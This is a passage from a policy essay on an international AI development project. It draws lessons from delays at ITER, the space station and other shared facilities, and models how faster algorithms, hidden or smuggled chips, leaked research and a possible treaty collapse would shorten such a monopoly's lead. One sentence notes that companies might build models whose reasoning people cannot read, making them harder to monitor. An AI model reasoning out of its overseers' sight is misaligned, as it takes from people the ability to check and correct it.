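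The council avoided hard decisions. According to GAO, outside assessors found in 2013 that the council had not acted on many recommendations made four years earlier. They attributed this to its reliance on consensus. They also found that senior managers had refused to change the official schedule even when staff had worked out more realistic ones, and had not let staff challenge it openly.

ITER's members mostly contribute parts instead of money. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the reactor's chamber, for example, and Europe is responsible for the other five. ITER's *FAQs* concede that dividing the manufacturing "considerably added to the complexity of the project", and explain that members wanted their own industries to learn how to build fusion plants. Under this system, a delay in one place causes delays elsewhere. When a review in 2007 called for extensive design changes,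 ITER was late in telling the Americans what their parts had to do, so the Americans were late in making them.

National budgets also caused problems. The United States planned to spend a flat $225 million a year, but for 2015 the administration asked Congress for only $150 million. American officials admitted to GAO that even the flat plan made the schedule long and inefficient, with idle gaps between designing some systems and building them.

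Much of the delay would probably have happened under a single government, though. ITER's main ring of magnets has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the previous record holder. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, the Americans believed the design was 80 to 90 percent complete, but it turned out to be about 40 percent. In 2024, ITER attributed the delay to the Covid pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, quality problems and optimistic planning. Slides by Alain Becoulet of ITER add late deliveries and difficulties with the regulator. Neither list includes the international structure, but ITER depends on its members for money and so has reason not to blame them. Splitting the contracts may also have contributed to the late deliveries.

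### Other shared facilities

Four other projects help show which features of an international structure cause delay. The ITER dates are the American expectation of 2008 and the current plan.

| Project | Milestone | Year of plan | Planned | Actual | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | First operation | 2008 | 2016 | 2034 (expected) | 18 |
| International Space Station | Assembly complete | 1994 | 2002 | 2011 | 9 |
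| James Webb Space Telescope | Launch | 2008 | 2014 | 2021 | 7 |
| Square Kilometre Array | Start of construction | 2012 | 2016 | 2021 | 5 |
| Large Hadron Collider | First beam | 1996 | 2005 | 2008 | 3 |

The International Space Station was delayed by about two years because one partner, Russia, was short of money for its space programme. Russia was due to supply the module with the first living quarters in April 1998 but did not launch it until July 2000. The longest interruption came after the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, an accident unrelated to the partnership. The United States grounded its shuttles, which carried the station's large parts, and assembly did not resume until 2006.

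Having foreign partners caused hardly any of the Webb telescope's seven-year delay. The project was mostly American, although Europe supplied the rocket, and both Europe and Canada supplied instruments. Reviewers blamed the delay on NASA's budgeting and management, and later on mistakes by its main contractor, which cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent.

The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of giant radio telescopes, avoided a deadlock like ITER's by giving one telescope to each of the rival hosts, Australia and South Africa, but this meant running construction sites on two continents. The observatory also needed a treaty, which its members signed in March 2019 and which came into force in January 2021, a few months before construction began. Designers used some of the earlier delay to fit the project to its budget, so diplomacy did not account for all of the five years.

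The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was delayed least, although many states backed it. CERN, the laboratory that built it, had existed since 1954 and already owned a suitable tunnel, and its members paid cash into a common budget. The project still had problems where partners' work had to fit together. In 2007, for example, magnets supplied by an American laboratory failed a pressure test. But the most serious setback came nine days after the first beam, when a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of the machine, which took more than a year to repair.

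The contrast between ITER and the collider suggests that the number of countries matters less than what they have to agree on. CERN's members could argue about how much to pay, but they did not each have to build a piece of every major system.

### Delays in national projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from railways to software. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule. In a study he co-wrote, 245 large dams took on average 44 percent longer to build than planned. Measured the same way, from the plan year in the table, the collider overran by 33 percent, the space station by 113 percent, the Webb telescope by 117 percent and ITER by 225 percent. International projects can therefore overrun less than the average dam, as the collider did, and mostly national ones like the Webb telescope can overrun about as much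 as the space station.

Dams are a lenient standard for fusion reactors, because engineers have built thousands of them. But even projects that use familiar technology can run very late. RailMarket's *EU auditors confirm 2030 TEN-T core network deadline missed* reports that five big European transport projects with usable data were on average 17 years behind their original schedules in 2025, up from 11 years in 2020. Some of these routes cross borders, but the Basque high-speed railway, which was due to open in 2010 and will now open in 2030 at the earliest, lies in Spain.

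The two best-defined delays from sharing control are ITER's 18 months of talks about its site and the 27 months by which the Russian module was late. They equal about 19 and 28 percent of the eight years that each project's plan in the table allowed. If sharing control added the same proportions to two years of AI development, the delay would be roughly five to seven months. This estimate is rough because it leaves out ITER's years of slower decisions and awkward contracts, and because it uses two projects that had conspicuous disputes.

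### Two projects that were fast

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with the goal of reading all of human DNA, involved laboratories in six countries and finished in April 2003, more than two years early. Competition was one reason. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome in three years, and a few months later the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, and the project concentrated most of the work in five large centres, which reduced the need for coordination. The 2003 version still had gaps, which other scientists did not fill until 2022.

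An international AI project would remove rivals like Celera among its own members, but a strong developer outside the project could have the same effect. If members thought China was about to overtake them, they might quickly agree on budgets and managers, which would eliminate the accidental part of the delay just when the race had become most dangerous.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its proposed AI project, was fast for different reasons. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States passed a law in August 1962 to create a global system and signed interim agreements with its partners in August 1964. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

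Intelsat took longer than the eight months between agreement and launch, because COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the satellite before the agreements existed. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes at first and negotiated with a small group of allies who had no realistic way to build a rival. To save time, the partners postponed their hardest arguments, and the permanent agreements took another four years to negotiate and bring into force.

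Intelsat's voting rules also limited deadlock. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percent from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply that 8.5 percent without Europe. ITER's council could also put matters to a vote, but it relied on consensus.

Even so, according to Forethought, the telephone company AT&T could probably have set up an international network sooner than Intelsat did, using simpler satellites in lower orbits. That network would have served mainly rich countries. The US government preferred to reach the developing world, and in effect accepted some delay to do so.

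### What would be different about AI

A new AI project could avoid spending decades building its first machine by taking over data centres that already run, hiring their staff and continuing to train their existing models. Under Forethought's plan, companies would do the work and the United States would settle most day-to-day matters, partly to avoid bureaucratic delays. This arrangement looks more like Intelsat than ITER. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* goes further and proposes working through existing corporations with shareholders around the world. It describes this as more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if time is short.

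The project could run into some of ITER's problems as it grew. Forethought's draft puts half of the computing power in founding members other than the United States, and they might disagree over where to build new data centres, as ITER's members did over Cadarache. The United States also depends on allies more than it did in the 1960s, and the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based, could hold out for better terms.

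Negotiating a treaty would not itself delay AI. Nobody could build the ITER reactor while its members argued about a site, but AI companies would keep training models while diplomats negotiated, so slow talks would postpone the end of the race. If governments began talks in December 2026 and took two years, as Intelsat's founders did, they would finish after early 2028, Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

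Once the project existed, its disputes might not slow the most dangerous work either. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model but not to run each experiment. If each vote took two months and researchers kept working in the meantime, customers would get each model two months late, but capabilities research would hardly slow down, except through lost revenue. A council that also had to approve each large training run would slow research much more.

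Safety work might suffer more than capabilities research, because much of it depends on people outside the project. Independent evaluators need access to models, and outside researchers may need the models themselves, but releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) would require another two-thirds vote. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away. If friction slows capabilities research by 20 percent, the project reaches that level in 30 months. If it slows safety work by 30 percent, the project gets 21 months' worth of safety research done in that time, three months less than it would have without the friction.

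Consensus is also as likely to block caution as haste. ITER's council put off fixing problems that its assessors had pointed out, and its managers suppressed bad news about the schedule. An AI project run that way might ignore staff who wanted to stop a training run. Much depends on the voting rule. Deadlock would halt training if continuing required two-thirds of the votes, but would let it continue if stopping required two-thirds.

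### Chosen and accidental delay

A project that decides to slow down can choose when to do so and keep its safety teams supplied with chips. Another proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, so that governments could draft treaties. A month lost to an argument over a director's nationality, by contrast, could come years before the dangerous period, and nobody would have planned how to use it.

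ITER has had both kinds of delay. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. This stop was deliberate, and the regulator did not have to meet ITER's deadlines. The 2024 schedule also makes some use of ITER's earlier delays by adding tests of some magnets at their operating temperature before installation and giving engineers longer to check the machine before experiments begin.

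Accidental delay often holds up the most useful work. After the Columbia disaster, the partners cut the space station's crew from three to two, who had to spend much of their time on maintenance and had little left for research. An AI project short of money might likewise keep its data centres running and cut the studies that did not help with the next model.

Delays can also make a project rush. By 2014 the senator who oversaw ITER's American funding was threatening to withdraw it. Two years later ITER adopted a schedule that aimed for first plasma as quickly as possible, even though the test would have had little scientific value. An AI project that had lost a year to budget disputes might face similar pressure to show results, and its members could be less willing to agree if its safety teams asked for a pause.

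## How better algorithms shorten a monopoly's time

An international project could control almost all the world's AI chips and still run out of time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. As these methods spread, a developer with a small stock of hidden chips can eventually build a system that once required the largest data centres. The sooner that happens, the less time the project has to proceed slowly.

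### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a capability and calculating how much less computation newer models need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. They suggested that if efficiency doubled only every five years, it would be a sign that progress had slowed.

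Language models are harder to compare over time, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new ones get full marks on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by using overlapping results to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training computation *F*:

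*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share training methods, so differences in capability come from computation alone. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with roughly a sixth of the computation, because ln *F* could fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly six.

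That figure of six is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only three families. The two older ones give factors of four and five. The newest gives 20, the estimate Ho and colleagues trust least.

Other estimates vary almost as much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a factor of about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists two estimates of three and one of 16 in its newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The newsletter's author, who worked on some of these studies, guesses ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. A simple comparison in the newsletter implies a lower factor of two to five a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

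The companies think algorithms matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Outside estimates roughly agree. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of progress.

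Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Forethought's draft treaty would let companies build models like those without the project's approval, because its limit is 10^27 operations, so the project would hardly have a monopoly. Even under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24, a legal training run could match a 10^26-operation model after about two and a half years if the computation needed to match it fell sixfold a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that monitoring would have to cover more and more chips or start with wide coverage.

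A limit on capability itself would not go out of date in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as extra chips do, so both would count towards the limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Such a limit would also fail to constrain a developer that hides its models.

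### How long an outsider needs to catch up

Suppose a dangerous system would take *N* operations to train today, and an outsider can supply only a fraction *f* of that. Each year the requirement falls by a factor *g*, and the outsider's own computing power grows by a factor *h*. After *t* years the system takes *N* / *g*^*t* operations, and the outsider can supply *f* × *N* × *h*^*t*. The outsider catches up when these are equal, which happens when (*g* × *h*)^*t* = 1/*f*, or

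*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g* × *h*)

If *f* is 1.5 percent, the outsider is short by a factor of about 67. If its stock of chips stays constant (*h* = 1) and the requirement falls sixfold each year, the shortfall drops to a factor of 11 after one year and just under 2 after two years, and disappears after about 2.3 years. The table gives the catch-up time in years for other values, also with a constant stock. The last row might describe a university's computing cluster.

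| Share of the needed computation (*f*) | *g* = 6 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 percent | 2.3 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.15 percent | 3.6 | 5.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.001 percent | 6.4 | 10.5 | 28.4 |

*f* is the outsider's chips as a share of the chips the dangerous system needs, which is easy to confuse with a share of the world's chips. The 1.5 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported in *Introducing Plan A*, of the share of existing chips that inspectors would fail to find. An outsider with those chips has an *f* of 1.5 percent only if the dangerous system needs all the chips in the world. If it needs a tenth of them, *f* is 15 percent, and at *g* = 6 the outsider catches up in about a year.

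Slowing algorithmic progress can add much more time than finding more hidden chips. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its value adds about 1.3 years at *g* = 6 and 2.1 years at *g* = 3, whatever *f* was to begin with. Slowing progress from *g* = 3 to *g* = 1.5 adds 6.5 years when *f* is 1.5 percent. To gain as much by seizing chips at *g* = 3, inspectors would have to find more than 99.9 percent of the outsider's remaining chips.

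Growth in the outsider's own stock matters most when algorithms improve slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify* puts the improvement in computation per dollar at a factor of about 1.3 a year. If the outsider's stock grew at that rate, its catch-up time would fall from 10.4 years to 6.3 at *g* = 1.5, but only from 2.3 to 2.0 at *g* = 6.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Its model is more detailed than the simple formula, which, with an *f* of 1.5 percent, gives ten years only if *g* is about 1.5. Every central estimate of the recent rate for language models is higher. Plan A therefore depends on algorithms improving much more slowly than they have recently.

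### Why progress might slow once the race ends

Researchers measured these rates while companies were spending heavily on staff and experiments. An international project could slow discovery by spending less on either. Because efficiency gains compound, halving the rate of discovery reduces *g* to its square root, so a yearly factor of six becomes about 2.4. The catch-up time then doubles, from 2.3 years to 4.7 in the 1.5 percent case.

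Getting from *g* = 6 to *g* = 1.5 would take a much larger cut, to about 23 percent of the present rate of discovery. Cotra assumes that discovery grows with the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. On that assumption, a project that kept all its researchers on capabilities would have to cut that computing power by about 95 percent. It could instead cut both labour and computing power by about 77 percent, perhaps by moving most of its capabilities researchers to alignment.

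Some evidence suggests that limits on computing power would slow algorithmic progress by more than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

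To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale. At a very small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period might have been only 20-fold.

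If most gains depend on scale, past rates of efficiency growth partly reflect the growth of training runs. In a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. An outsider who already uses transformers would gain nothing from this kind of progress, so the *g* that matters for catching up could be well below the measured one.

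Large experiments may also be necessary for finding new methods. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The reverse can also happen, so researchers with few chips might discard a valuable method that seemed useless in their tests. A project that stopped running large experiments would therefore probably make fewer discoveries that could leak, and outsiders would struggle to make those discoveries themselves.

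An outsider with 1.5 percent of the computation used to train a 10^26-operation model would have 1.5 × 10^24 operations, more than a hundred times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. At that scale, it would get most of the benefit of transformers. Its smaller scale would hold it back only if future methods helped mainly in even larger training runs.

The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they extrapolated far beyond it. Their study covers methods only up to 2023, so it omits the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Epoch AI pointed out in its newsletter that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if gains come mostly from scaling up. Kaplan's figures for the 2026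 Claude models add to this difficulty.

Better training data may explain more of the recent progress than better model design does. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public training data since 2019. On what they call a naive interpretation, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from finding, filtering and arranging better data.

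This would help a monopoly, because a researcher can memorise a new model design and take it to another country, but can't do that with an enormous dataset. The exception is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the computation. An outsider who could save that much computation would close most of a 67-fold gap at once. But distillation can't make a model much more capable than its teacher, so the project could largely prevent outsiders from catching up this way by not releasing its most dangerous systems.

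### Why progress might speed up

AI systems that do research could push *g* the other way. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that finding better algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which companies may be able to automate early. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, a yearly factor of 6 would become 36, and an outsider with 1.5 percent of the needed computation would catch up in about 1.2 years.

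The extreme case is an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Economists of AI describe it with a number *r*, where each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, better AI researchers improve the software fast enough to sustain the acceleration without more chips. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that many of them assumed too little past progress, which would make *r* too low, but also ignored the contribution of larger training runs, which would make it too high. The newsletter leans against an explosion but gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year. At that rate, an outsider with 1.5 percent of the compute would catch up in four or five months.

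A hidden project would struggle to start such an explosion itself, because the AIs doing the research would also need chips. The greater danger is that outsiders obtain discoveries the international project made with its own chips. So *g* depends on what the international project chooses to study and how much of its research leaks.

### Publishing the research or restricting it

Plan A would open almost all AI research to everyone, not just the parties to the deal. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains that the public would see frontier developers' code, experiments and documentation. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres.

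The supplement compares this with two more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure site but could go home, and auditors would release redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not send any information out. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, what share of algorithmic progress would leak in each case.

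If a share *s* leaks and the outsider discovers nothing itself, its *g* is the project's own *g* raised to the power *s*. On that assumption, an outsider with 1.5 percent of the needed computation would take this many years to catch up:

| Arrangement | Share leaked | Project improves by 3 a year | Project improves by 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67 percent | 5.7 | 15.5 |
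| Filtered transparency | 47 percent | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Algorithmic security | 14 percent | 27.3 | 74.0 |

The longest times are unrealistic, because over several decades outsiders would make discoveries of their own. The shorter ones show why the AI Futures Project emphasizes slowing research more than hiding it. If the monopoly project improves its algorithms threefold a year, filtering what it publishes adds 2.4 years. Publishing everything but slowing improvement to 1.5-fold a year adds almost ten. Plan A would have governments limit algorithmic research directly and get most improvement from larger training runs, which outsiders can't copy without chips.

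The main argument for publication is that secrecy would make regulation worse. Governments would have to decide which methods are too dangerous and whether a developer's safety case holds up. If only company employees and a few officials could see the research, the best-informed people would also have the strongest interest in approving it. Publication would let academics and rival companies find mistakes. It would also let far more alignment researchers work with the latest models, so more alignment work would get done in the time gained. And it would help the public spot violations that a few overworked auditors might miss.

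Publication should also weaken the incentive to find new algorithms. Today a company might develop models that reason in a form people can't read, even though this makes them harder to monitor, because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If everyone could copy the method, the company would gain little from it. This effect may be weaker than the AI Futures Project expects, since a company that finds a better method can still use it before others catch up.

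Critics of Plan A who want to restrict publication see the free exchange of ideas as one of the main causes of AI progress. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. These critics want to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries so that the whole field moves more slowly. They note that the United States has long restricted publication on nuclear weapons and military radar. They also worry that a completely new kind of algorithm could reach superintelligence on modest hardware. In the formula, that would be a sudden jump in efficiency, and no agreement about large data centres would contain it.

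Restrictions also have problems. An algorithm can be short enough to remember, and the AI Futures Project considers it incredibly difficult to protect one from a determined state. If inspectors from the United States and China worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, even one kept from the public, and could use it in secret. Limits on what scientists may say would also make it harder for voters to judge whether AI is safe. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that full publication might discourage developers from running tests that could embarrass them.

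An international monopoly would have less reason to publish than the companies in Plan A. It would have no competitors inside the agreement, so it would not need to publish to calm a race for better algorithms, and it could more easily keep a discovery within one organisation. But it would need outside scrutiny even more, because no rival developer could check its work. It could publish its safety cases and alignment research results while withholding methods that mainly save computation. These categories often overlap, since outsiders may need to know how a model was trained to judge whether it is safe. In doubtful cases the project could delay publication, because it cannot take back a method once it is released.

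## Rivals, hidden chips and the lifespan of an agreement

An international project without China could slow down only until Chinese developers caught up. Even if China joined, someone might hide enough chips to keep developing AI in secret, and any government could later withdraw.

### America's lead over China

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more".

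Stanford University's annual AI Index, published the same month, described the gap as "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. On Epoch AI's index, however, no Chinese model has led at any point since 2023. Even a small gap in scores may take months of work to close.

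Evidence from later in 2026 fits Epoch AI's estimate better. Since January, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models (Epoch AI). In October, the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). About half a year is a reasonable guess for the American lead, though Chinese companies may have better unreleased models. A shortage of experts could also shrink the lead. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports that the flow of technology experts to the United States has slowed to a trickle.

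A project with a seven-month lead over China could use it by stopping for seven months or by working at half speed for 14. Either way, the project would be delayed by seven months and would then have to speed up again or let China pass.

Theft could end the lead at once. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that stole them would need only the chips to run it. Distillation, or training on the leader's outputs, shortens the lead more gradually. Anthropic says China is close behind because of distillation and the evasion of US export controls on chips. It thinks that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from stopping both, but its explanation fits the figures on chips fairly well.

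Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At the end of 2025 China had computing power equivalent to about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so one would expect it to be further behind in AI. Copying could explain why it isn't, but so could published research, or the fact that American companies divide their chips among rival projects and a huge number of customers. If copying is the main reason, a project that guarded its files and kept its best models off the market would have a longer lead than the companies have now.

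China will probably remain short of chips for years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls strictly. A project without China could therefore keep a large lead in chips for much longer than its lead in models.

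China might prefer to join an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* argues that because China is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position. That argument weakens as the gap closes, even more so if Chinese leaders believe Stanford's figures.

### How many chips could stay hidden

If China did join, the main remaining danger would be compute left outside the agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of export controls, about 3 percent of the world's stock. That implies a world total of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025.

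The stock's total capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year, and at that rate the stock would reach about 57 million at the end of 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023 (Epoch AI).

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. With a stock equivalent to 57 million H100s, the untraced 1.5 percent would equal about 860,000 H100s, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. If governments waited another year and the stock kept growing at the same rate, the same percentage would leave the equivalent of more than two million H100s untraced.

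According to *Introducing Plan A*, most AI chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Inspectors at the few factories that produce AI chips would track new ones.

Electricity use would also help reveal hidden chips. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 860,000 would need nearly one gigawatt, enough for about 700,000 American homes. A single site that large would be very hard to hide. Forty sites of about 23 megawatts each would attract less attention, but training one model across all of them would be harder.

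Public data fall far short of covering 98.5 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to cover an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a "significant minority" of the world's AI computing power to unnamed other customers. Even the total is uncertain, since most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. To know that they had found 98.5 percent, inspectors would need to know the total to within a percent or two. They could probably learn from Nvidia's accounts how many chips it had sold, but for Huawei's chips, American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records.

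Many of the smuggled chips would probably turn up if the Chinese government joined an agreement and ordered owners to declare their chips, because the smugglers were hiding them from American officials and reselling them is legal inside China. The smuggling figure of 3 percent is therefore weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, even though it is twice the share that inspectors are supposed to miss.

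Investigators have also found a good deal without China's help. Public allegations already account for nearly 300,000 of the estimated 660,000. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

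Exempt chips look like a smaller problem for now. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would exempt anyone with up to 16 H100s, so a secret project that needed 500,000 would have to get them from more than 31,000 exempt owners.

### Why a hidden project might need a decade

The AI Futures Project's forecast of more than a decade assumes that a hidden project would have very few chips. In its scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world has around 200 million then and uses about half of them for AI research, so the hidden project has 0.5 percent as many chips as all the open research.

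The forecast is based on fewer hidden chips than the tracing estimate seems to allow. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of 200 million chips, three million would be hidden, six times as many. The two figures are easier to reconcile if the 1.5 percent applies only to the cheating country's chips, but *Introducing Plan A* uses it both for all existing chips and for China's alone.

The decade depends most on slow algorithmic progress. Suppose a dangerous system needs as many chips as all the open research has in 2029. By the catch-up formula, a hidden project with 0.5 percent of those chips could build one in about three years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, which is close to the central estimate of the recent rate. If they improved threefold a year, it would take about five years. It would take ten only if they improved about 1.7-fold a year, and even at that rate a project with three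 million hidden chips would take less than seven.

The forecast therefore assumes that Plan A's limits on algorithmic research would work. If governments controlled the chips but failed to slow that research, they should expect closer to three years than ten.

A hidden project's prospects also depend on how capable AI models are when the agreement begins. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. A hidden project could start with the best models its government had already built, stolen or downloaded, and open-weight models can't be recalled. If those models could already do much of the research, the project would need less time and fewer people, which would also make it easier to keep secret.

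Chip failures would slow the hidden project down. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks most AI chips break after about five years, though Epoch AI says only that they generally last several years and that the exact figure is controversial. If a fifth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, the ten-year case would take about 17 years, while the three-year case would take only about five months longer.

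The project would also have to stay secret the whole time. The same commenter puts the chance that spies would discover it at over 70 percent. The AI Futures Project expects better lie detectors and monitoring to make governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. But neither technology is ready yet, and a project that needed only three years might finish before they are.

### How long an agreement might last

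*Introducing Plan A* ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, ahead of hidden projects. It cites nuclear agreements as precedents. The two START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades between them. Russia suspended the second, New START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. But the United States left the deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in May 2018, little more than two years after it took effect, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

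Even the START treaties left a 14-month gap between the first treaty's expiry in December 2009 and New START taking effect in February 2011. During that time, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's weapons. This did little harm because nuclear arsenals change slowly. A gap that long could matter more in AI, because it is twice America's average lead over China.

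Three agreements are too few to reliably predict how long a fourth would last, but even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. A deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. At 10 percent a year, that chance would fall to 35 percent.

Better inspections would not remove all of that risk. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken the rules but can't give it a reason to keep accepting them as its leaders and relative power change. The Iran deal supports this point, since the United States left while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman also doubts that the system could work without trust, because each side would have to accept the other's initial count of its chips and trust it not to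 use inspections for spying.

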